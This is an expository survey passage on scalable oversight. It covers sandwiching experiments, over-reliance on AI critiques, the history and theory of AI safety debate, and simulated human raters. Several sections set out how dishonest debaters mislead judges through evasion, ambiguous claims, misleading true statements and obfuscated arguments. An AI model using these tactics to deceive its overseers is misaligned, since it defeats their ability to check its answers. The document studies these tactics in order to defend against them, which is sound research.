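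The main study was a final test, and it gives some support for using a simulated checker, or verifier, in training. However, when the verifier was too small, training became unstable and produced poor explanations. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the explanations were again hard to read. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it doesn't yet offer a way to check work when nobody knows the correct answer.

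### Testing help on people who know less

Reviewers may eventually have to judge work that no available expert can check. A *sandwiching* experiment, an idea Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, imitates this situation with a task that experts can still do. The model is better at the task than ordinary participants but worse than the experts. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and the experts then judge the result.

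In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and the researchers used questions with known answers instead of expert judges. One group answered specialised exam questions, and the other had five minutes to answer a question about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

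| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants did well by questioning the model in small steps. With exam questions, they asked for facts before an answer, or restarted the conversation and asked whether each option was true. With stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

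These results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues removed one person from each group for doing too well alone, which made sense for a test of non-experts but made it harder to see when the model's help was useless. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which methods worked. People supervising a more capable model wouldn't have this advantage. When the exam group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

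Later experiments had more difficulty improving on the model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two human studies, with questions from several fields, in which no tested procedure had an overall advantage over simply letting people consult the model. The model was already highly accurate, so participants had less to add. Researchers still use sandwiching, as in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), in which non-experts guide a model and experts judge how well the result matches what they wanted.

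### When help makes people less careful

People who rely too much on a critique tool accept its mistakes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, in which case the rater's judgement would add nothing.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's preferred answer was right, but didn't improve significantly when it was wrong. They adopted the model's preferred answer 61% of the time when it was wrong, so showing them an alternative often wasn't enough to make them reject it.

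A redesigned display can also increase people's confidence without making them much better at finding errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a series of user studies on how people check the recorded actions of an AI agent that uses a web browser. The researchers redesigned the display of that record to make errors easier to find, then tested it on people again. According to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the new display raised people's confidence more than it improved their accuracy. People who missed errors were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large difference.

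In a short, timed task, people found more faulty AI-written explanations with the visual tool *ExCritique* (2026) than with a simpler one. But a critique tool can also make people's judgements too similar. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers read the same AI-written critique of a scientific paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings had been 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have corrected some poor judgements, or it may have anchored everyone to the same view. Four reviewers are too few to tell, but agreement is weaker evidence when everyone has read the same critique.

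### Showing evidence without a verdict

One response is to show raters the tool's evidence but hide its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, chose quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

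The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time overall, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters were right 71.3% of the time. Having people check just these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on these difficult sentences, giving each kind to a separate group of raters. A tenth group had no help. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters.

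| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |

Reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy enough when it was wrong to cancel the benefit. Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. When the AI was wrong, the small gain from quotations could be due to chance, but they didn't seem to mislead raters. A wrong verdict can still come with useful quotations, which raters may interpret better than the AI did.

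Jain and colleagues tried this design again with a larger group. The combined system reached 91.3% when it used the majority vote of raters who saw the evidence, compared with 89.3% for the earlier system with unassisted raters. The evidence may not explain the whole gain, because some of the raters had already practised in earlier rounds of the experiment.

By a later round, practice had raised the average accuracy of unassisted raters on all the sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, search results and quotations no longer helped them significantly, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. Dividing the work between the AI and people still helped, reaching 90.3% accuracy. Jain and colleagues concluded that designers have to keep adapting the help as raters improve. A tool that passes a single test with new raters could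 therefore become useless or even harmful after they have used it for a while.

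## What did human debates change in the rules of debate?

People who read an AI-written critique still have to decide whether to believe it, which might be easier if another AI could answer the critique and the two could debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through such debates. Language models couldn't yet argue well enough to test the idea, so researchers asked people to play the debaters. The people playing dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, so the researchers repeatedly changed the rules.

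### The original proposal

The simplest version of debate has four steps:

1. Two AI debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true, useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that's true, debaters that learn to win should also learn to be honest, even about questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

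Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the debaters are good, each will raise its strongest point, so the judge can treat a short exchange as evidence about all the arguments they could have made, without hearing every fact about both places.

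Irving and colleagues also had a mathematical reason for optimism. They showed that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, a judge who only checks a proposed answer can settle problems in NP, which is probably a much smaller class.

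There was little experimental evidence. A program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debating programs chose them. In an informal game, two people saw a photo and argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog, before a judge who couldn't see the photo. Each debater could reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won, but Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this might not carry over to complex moral questions.

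### Why let people play the debaters?

A year later, Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI, proposed experiments with no AI in them at all. Their article *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggested that two people should debate in front of a third, so that researchers could find problems with human judges before AI debaters were ready. Besides listing seven research questions about judges, they set out conditions for a useful test:

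- The experimenters know the right answer, but the judge doesn't.
- The wrong answer is plausible.
- The debaters know more than the judge.
- The full argument is too long to fit in the debate.
- The judge can check some facts.
- The liar doesn't give the game away through "tells", such as tone of voice or long pauses.

The cat-and-dog game meets most of these conditions, but human players can give away that they are lying. A judge could ask both players to name as many details of the photo as they can in 15 seconds. A person who has to invent details would fall behind, but an AI might not.

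Irving and Askell also described an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science. To avoid giving away who was lying, the debaters had little contact with the non-expert judge while they wrote their arguments. The judge picked the liar because they misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and other people then judged the finished transcript. This change fixed the misunderstanding but brought back some of the contact that the researchers had tried to avoid.

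### OpenAI's physics debates

Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI took up this plan in 2019 and 2020. Their project is the most complete example of an iterative user study in alignment research, because they repeatedly found a way for a dishonest debater to win, changed the rules and held more debates. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* lists the problems they found and the change they made for each.

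The debates were about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Puzzles like this need little calculation, so the debaters could understand them thoroughly while the judges stayed confused. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one.

The team first planned to show finished debates to many workers on Mechanical Turk and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen no arguments or only one explanation. But the workers tended to rush. When the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters, free-form debates still failed, even with smart, motivated people who spent about an hour on them.

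The researchers wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, not just a small statistical benefit. They set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts, with at most ten minutes for the judge to read the debate and decide. They also moved most of the testing inside the team so that they could try new rules quickly. They screened judges recruited online with a short test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which showed that the puzzles would still be hard for them.

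### Evasion and misleading arguments

In free-form debates, dishonest debaters could pretend not to understand a question, reply with a question of their own or keep repeating their best point. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters gave an answer with several supporting claims, and each could object to the other's claims. One disputed claim then became the topic of the next round. The judge awarded the whole debate to the winner of the last round, which was supposed to be about something small enough to judge directly. The team also told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so a debater caught lying should lose.

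This made it harder to change the subject, but a debater could still mislead people with true statements. Suppose a debater argues that a shop made a profit because it raised its prices and sold more goods than last year. Both claims may be true even if the shop lost money because its costs rose faster. An opponent who has to challenge one of the claims will lose, because the mistake is in the step from the claims to the conclusion.

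The new rules added a question to every round about which answer the claims really supported. An honest debater could make this question the topic of the next round and explain what was misleading. The team called this a "meta-debate". The rules also required both debaters to present their arguments at the same time, because dishonest debaters who went first could frame the problem misleadingly and leave their opponents with nothing to do but attack that framing.

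The rules also changed to have judges choose the better of two answers to a question, rather than decide whether a statement was true. Some statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king.

### How many primes are there up to 10?

Structured rounds created a new problem, because debaters had to explain difficult ideas in very few words. Their statements could be ambiguous, and dishonest debaters could choose whichever meaning suited them at the time.

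For example, suppose a dishonest debater says there are five prime numbers up to 10. There are actually four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater supports the answer with two claims:

- There are three primes between 0 and 5.
- There are two primes between 5 and 10.

If the opponent challenges the claim about 0 to 5, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent challenges the other claim, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each list looks fine by itself, and the judge may not notice that 5 is in both.

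Ambiguity was harder to point out in the physics debates than in this simple example. A phrase like "the iceberg's displacement" could include the air bubble or leave it out, and explaining why the difference mattered could take more words than the honest debater had.

The team's solution was *cross-examination*. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the program saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy doesn't know which claim the debate has moved on to. The honest debater can therefore ask what "between 5 and 10" means before deciding what to challenge:

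| The copy's answer | What the honest debater does |
|---|---|
| The range includes 5 | Challenges the total, because 3 + 2 counts the number 5 twice |
| The range starts after 5 | Challenges the claim about 5 to 10, because 7 is the only prime left |
| Different copies give different answers | Shows the contradiction to the judge |

Human debaters could not save copies of themselves, so they approximated this by telling each other in advance how they would answer questions about their statements. If an answer still came as a surprise, they resumed the debate from the earlier point. This required good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. The team also designed a version in which a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions.

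Cross-examination, an idea that came from watching people exploit vague words, also strengthened the mathematical case for debate. The researchers proved that with this rule, perfect debaters could settle problems in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

### Endless debates and overconfident answers

A dishonest debater who sometimes chooses the next topic can keep choosing the same question, so the debate may never reach a claim that the judge can check. To prevent this, the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing a topic. The debate ends if neither debater accepts the deduction, and if both accept it, one of them is chosen at random.

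The rules also had to change to handle uncertain claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, but the dishonest debater says 99.99%. In the 98 cases out of 100 where the claim is true, that answer will look slightly better than an honest answer of 98%. A debater trained only to win as often as possible will therefore learn to exaggerate.

The new rules used a scoring rule, which also accounts for how much better or worse each answer was. One such rule scores a debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over 100 claims like this one, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 points on its opponent 98 times (about 2 in total) but loses 5.3 points twice (about 10.6 in total), so exaggerating no longer helps it.

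The honest debater may also know that two claims can't both be true without knowing which one is false. If it gives each claim a 50% chance, the judge might conclude that both have a 25% chance of being true together. The new rules made each answer depend on earlier ones, so the honest debater could give the first claim a 50% chance and then say that, if the first is true, the second has a 0% chance.

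### Arguments with a mistake that nobody can find

The team did not find a solution for what Barnes and Christiano call "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which claim to challenge.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so it must have factors, but doesn't reveal them. No publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time.

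Suppose a dishonest debater says RSA-2048 has no factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number by repeating this on smaller and smaller ranges. Without this ability, the honest debater has to guess. If only one of the two claims is false each time, the chance of guessing correctly through 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The debate will almost certainly end on a true claim, and the dishonest debater will win.

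Barnes and Christiano used factoring as a simple illustration of a more general problem, which seemed to affect every physics puzzle they had studied. They don't think factoring itself would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably convince a judge that checking the proof behind the test is much easier than searching for factors.

Judges can't reject an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be long too. In some of the honest physics arguments, the team had written about 30 claims and was still less than halfway through. The honest debater could sometimes win only if the judge was at least 99% sure of a single claim, which is probably unreasonable to expect. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees something complicated that one debater says is sound and the other says must contain a mistake somewhere.

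This undermines the original mathematical case for debate, which assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the mistake. Debate was attractive mainly because nobody would have to check the whole argument. But Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, judges can trust only arguments that are robust to a few mistakes or small enough for the debaters to check thoroughly.

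The project clearly redesigned the rules, but it's hard to tell how much each new rule helped. The team published explanations and example debates but not success rates for each version of the rules. The people who designed the rules also did much of the testing. This matters more for the solutions, which a cleverer liar might still defeat, than for the failures, because one good example is enough to show that a rule can fail.

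Barnes and Christiano thought the same problem could limit iterated amplification, a related method in which an AI system learns from people who break hard questions into easier ones. Ought, a research organisation, had been studying this method in its Factored Cognition project, where teams of people split up questions and combined the answers without using AI. This approach can fail in the same way as debate if the team can't answer some of the smaller questions.

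### A new version of debate from theorists

The problem that people had found in the physics debates became a starting point for mathematical work. An early solution was to make debaters write out their entire argument, but this gives up the main advantage of debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the short debates and gave the debaters different jobs:

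1. The *prover* answers the question and divides its argument into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover chooses a claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can check.

The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it is wrong. A dishonest prover therefore has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities, whereas under the old rules the honest debater had to find the mistake in a dishonest argument.

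In the factoring example, suppose the prover divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that each range is empty. Both debaters know that one range contains a factor, but not which one. The estimator can give each claim a 75% chance of being true. If the prover says this is too low and a person then checks the range, the prover gains 0.25 when the range is empty and loses 0.75 when it isn't. The range is empty three times in four, so the prover's average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, and the prover no longer benefits from hiding the mistake.

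Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. First, an honest prover can always earn a positive score on average, whatever the estimator does, if it knows the answers to its own claims and its argument is *stable*. Second, even if the argument isn't stable, an honest estimator can prevent a dishonest prover from gaining from wrong answers, apart from a small margin of error, without using much more computing power than the prover.

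An argument is stable if small doubts about the individual claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be correct is much more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and exactly one step always fails, the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100.

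The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, such as a long mathematical proof that the prover can't find a more robust way to present. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable for the sake of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when they are this fragile.

The guarantees also get weaker as debates get longer. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels of smaller claims, the honest prover's guaranteed average score is only 1/256 (1/4⁴) of the most it could win in the final round. The estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims per round. This factor is 4,096 for four claims but about a billion for ten, so each round can contain only a few claims.

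In 2026, the researchers corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. The proof also assumes that the human judge answers the small question at the end correctly. The problem this design addresses came from human debates, but the paper doesn't test the design on people. Such a test could be useful, since judges in the physics debates often had trouble with small questions too.

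### Do debates help judges answer questions about stories?

While theorists worked on the rules, other researchers measured whether debates help people find the right answer. The early results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument came with one to three quotations. The researchers then asked 194 people to choose between two answers, with 90 seconds of access to the story. People did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

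The researchers suspected that the arguments had failed because the writers couldn't respond to each other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), which added a round of counterarguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. With the usual incentives, judges answered 72.2% of questions correctly after reading both rounds and 74.8% when they saw only quotations. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the arguments helped, even with the added round.

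Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection but changed much more. Their judges never saw the story and had to rely on what the debaters wrote and quoted. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. Their score was:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of extra rounds. For example, a judge who stops after two extra rounds and is 80% sure of the right answer scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. A judge who stops at the same point but is 80% sure of the wrong answer scores −2.42. This scoring rule rewards judges for reporting their real uncertainty and for continuing only when another round seems worth the penalty.

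The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from a university debate team, to both debate and judge, and also tried GPT-4 in the expert role.

| Who played the experts | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
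| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The difference for human experts was barely statistically significant. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. An opponent is most useful when a single expert would be good at misleading people, which wasn't yet true of GPT-4.

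In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody had a chance to correct them. Michael and colleagues suggested requiring another round in both cases, but didn't test this rule. They had dropped the earlier instruction to assume that one debater was completely honest, because even honest debaters sometimes misread the story. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it.

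*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported a later experiment with better AI debaters. People who read debates between language models were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. Selecting debaters that were better at persuading judges also made the judges more accurate. This suggests that more skilful debating favours the truth, as Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018.

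### Why did these results differ?

The studies gave judges different information. In the 2022 experiments, judges could search the story themselves and already had useful quotations, so the arguments added little. In the later experiments, the debaters controlled everything the judge knew about the story. If one of them left out an important passage, only the opponent could supply it. Michael and colleagues found that the lack of such an opponent was the main weakness of consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest expert.

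The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to quotations, which is a demanding test. Khan and colleagues' 60% baseline comes from people who lacked the information the debaters had, so some of the improvement to 88% probably came from the evidence in the debates rather than the arguing. Michael and colleagues isolated the effect of having an opponent, but they compared debate with a deliberately bad alternative, a consultant who lies half the time. None of these later results shows that judges with both sides' quotations would do worse without the arguments.

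Interaction and debating skill may have mattered too. The 2023 debaters could respond to a judge's misunderstandings, as in the second of Irving and Askell's expert debates, and many had years of practice. Michael and colleagues changed all of these things at once, so we don't know which one made the difference.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People usually have no opinion about a story they haven't read, but they often have one about politics or health. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear.

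In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims were true before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single consultant. The AI systems could cite scientific sources, and participants could ask them questions.

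| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped the mainstream judges and the sceptics by about the same amount. The groups differed mainly in how they responded to a consultant, who made the mainstream judges less accurate. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. For the sceptics, the final difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

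Part of the explanation may be that people find it hard to resist a single persuasive AI when they aren't sure of the answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were equally persuasive about true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own view. True claims had an advantage mainly when people were already confident in them. An opposing debater can provide objections that an unsure person wouldn't think of.

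Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger series of experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so practice couldn't affect the results. (The language models in the title served as judges in separate experiments.)

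Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy left it almost unchanged at around 50%. The improvement was statistically significant, but the debate group had only about 92 people, judging by the percentages, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Accuracy reached 61.3% in a larger pool that included people who read a debate before a group discussion. This is more convincing evidence that debate helps.

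These judges did much worse than those in the story experiments, probably because an argument about science is harder to check than a quotation from a story. Their debaters could make any claim in turns of up to 100 words, and a judge who knew nothing about the topic had little to check it against. Irving and Askell had included checkable facts among their conditions for this reason.

Carro and colleagues also tested using several judges instead of one, a remedy that Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards, and the accuracy of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The researchers calculated the votes from answers they had already collected, so voting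 still needs to be tested separately with new judges.

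## How well do simulated humans stand in for real ones?

Carro and colleagues ran their debate experiments with both people and language models as judges. People corrected their judgments through debate, but weaker AI models did not. A team that had tested only the models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about people. Most experiments on algorithms that learn from people still use a program in the person's place, so researchers need to know when the results carry over to real people.

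### The case for simulation

Simulation allows experiments that no team could run with volunteers. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts a robot with a rough reward function and uses comparisons to correct it. A training run on one of the robot-arm tasks could use 5,000 comparisons. Ten runs for each of four methods would bring that to 200,000 for one task, and the study had eight tasks. When the team turned to volunteers, the limit was 400 comparisons. Researchers can't reuse one set of human answers, because each agent produces its own clips, which need new answers.

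Researchers can also set exactly how often a simulated teacher makes mistakes. In one test, Cao and colleagues had the teacher answer a fixed share of questions wrong while a robot arm learned to press a button. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

| Share of wrong answers | Existing method | New method, hand-written starting reward | New method, starting reward learned from demonstrations |
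|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.0% | 98.8% | 46.5% |
| 15% | 2.3% | 46.0% | 28.8% |

The experiment shows how accurate a teacher has to be for each method to work, which is useful to know before recruiting anyone. But it can't show how accurate people are, which matters because a drop of five percentage points in accuracy cut the best method's success rate by more than half.

Simulated humans also don't get tired or come to harm. If Liang and colleagues had collected their hindsight ratings from real customers, they would have had to let thousands of people act on bad advice and, for example, buy the wrong television.

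A known reward function also makes failures easier to explain. If an agent trained by a real person behaves oddly, researchers may not be able to tell whether the algorithm failed or the person wanted that behavior.

### What do the programs assume?

The simplest simulated human adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the larger total. B-Pref, the set of tests that Lee and colleagues built in 2021, adds faults to this rule. Its main formula is the standard choice formula with two extra settings:

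P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) = Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ × rₜ

Here rₜ is the true reward at step t of clip A, and H is the number of steps in the clip. If γ is below 1, the sum gives the last step full weight and each earlier step less weight than the one after it.

| Fault | What the program does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Draws its answer from the formula | β = 1 |
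| Short memory | Gives earlier steps less weight | γ = 0.9 |
| Slips | Flips its answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold | A tenth of the agent's average reward for a clip of that length |
| Ties | Answers "equal" if the gap between the totals is below a threshold | The same |

When γ is 0.9, a step that comes ten steps before the end of the clip has a weight of 0.35. The two thresholds rise as the agent improves, so the program applies a stricter standard over time, as a person might.

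If one clip is worth 5 points more than the other, a teacher who chooses at random according to the formula is right 99% of the time, but a teacher who slips is still right only 90% of the time. An algorithm that handles errors between similar clips well may therefore do badly with a teacher who sometimes presses the wrong button.

None of these faults carries over from one question to the next. The program doesn't simulate a person who misunderstands the task for a whole session, changes their mind about what good behaviour is, or judges a clip by what the agent did ten minutes ago. MacGlashan and colleagues showed, in a study with a virtual dog, that people do judge an agent's behaviour by what it did earlier.

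It gets harder to write such a program when the feedback isn't a comparison. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes how to simulate six kinds:

- For ratings, the program divides the range of rewards into ten equal bands and gives a clip the number of its band. It can then add random noise.
- For demonstrations, it uses the best behaviour of several agents that have already learned the task.
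- For corrections, it has one of these agents take over partway, and keeps the result only if it earns more than the original.
- For descriptions, it groups similar situations and reports the average reward of each group.

The other two kinds are comparisons between clips and comparisons between groups of situations.

Descriptions generally gave the best results and held up well when the researchers added noise. But a program that can read the reward function can average the reward over a group of situations as easily as it can compare two clips. A person would find the averaging much harder than the comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect. So these experiments indicate how much an algorithm could learn from each kind of feedback, but they can't establish which kind a designer should ask people for. The researchers also call their noise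 a simple assumption and suggest fitting it to measurements of real people.

Researchers can also train the simulated human on data. A reward model trained on people's choices can judge new comparisons without access to any true reward, and it reflects at least some of what the original raters liked. It also reproduces their mistakes. If Ziegler and colleagues had trained a simulated rater on their 2019 data, it would have rewarded copying too. More recently, researchers have given a language model written instructions to act as a rater, a customer or a judge. This needs no training data, and the model can explain its choices, but it behaves like a person only as far as its own training happened to make it do so.

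### Policy Shaping, with a program and with people

One research group tested the same algorithm first on a simulated teacher and then on people. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Policy Shaping*. Two of them were Isbell, who had worked on Cobot, and Thomaz, who had created Sophie's Kitchen. By then it was clear that people's praise makes a poor reward, so the new algorithm treated "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best:

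P(action is right) = Cᐃ / (Cᐃ + (1 − C)ᐃ)

C is the probability that a piece of feedback is correct, and the raised triangle is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If C is 0.8, one "right" label gives an 80% probability that the action is best, two give 94% and three give 98.5%. If C is only 0.55, three "right" labels give 65%. The agent multiplies this probability by the estimate it has learned from playing the game.

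The researchers varied how often the simulated teacher gave feedback and how often that feedback was correct. They showed that Policy Shaping could outperform earlier methods in two simple video games and that it worked well with rare or inconsistent feedback.

In *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people teach an agent to play Pac-Man on two boards. The agent learned better from these people than from a simulated teacher whose feedback was based on one way to win.

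The researchers suggested that people don't discourage other ways of winning. The program, a supposedly perfect teacher, wrongly discouraged any step outside its own plan. Suppose Pac-Man can safely go left or right round an obstacle, and the program's winning route goes left. After the program marks a step to the right as wrong three times, the agent considers that step only 1.5% likely to be right (with C at 0.8). A person who can see that both routes work has no reason to object to it.

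The simulated teacher's silences were random, so they contained no information. Because people are silent for reasons, Cederborg and colleagues also had to decide whether to count a human teacher's silence as approval, disapproval or nothing. In their study with 26 participants, both this decision and the instructions to the teachers affected how useful the feedback was. The move to people therefore mainly changed how silence was interpreted. To confirm that a particular interpretation works best with new people, the researchers would have needed another round of teaching.

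### Scripted answers compared with human answers

In *offline* preference learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and comparisons between clips from it. This makes paired tests easier, because a person and a program can judge the same clips. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of a method that needs only ten comparisons per task. The method uses a model trained on videos to find other recorded clips that resemble those in the ten comparisons, then copies the answers to thousands of similar pairs.

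The human answers for the walking and hopping robots came from an earlier project. The answers for the robot-arm tasks were new and came from four people who weren't roboticists.

| Task | Scripted answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert behaviour | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, replayed training data | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium and expert behaviour | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
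| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The average score was slightly lower with human answers than with simulated ones, and the entire drop came from the two walker tasks. On the other five tasks, human answers did slightly better overall. Most of the drop came from one walker task, where the score fell by 17 points, much more than scores varied between training runs. The smaller drop on the other walker task could be due to chance. With only ten answers to copy, one unusual answer can affect a large share of the training data, so a different ten might have given a different result.

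The table also leaves out a task where the program did worse than people. For the hopper's replayed training data, scripted answers, even in large numbers, didn't work with any method Luu and colleagues tried, so they used human answers in their main results. They don't explain why people's answers worked. The program may have done worse because it counts only the reward inside the clip. A hopper that lunges forward and is about to fall can earn a high total before the clip ends, but a person would see the fall coming. This would fit Knox and colleagues' finding that people judge clips by more than the reward inside them, but nobody has tested it here.

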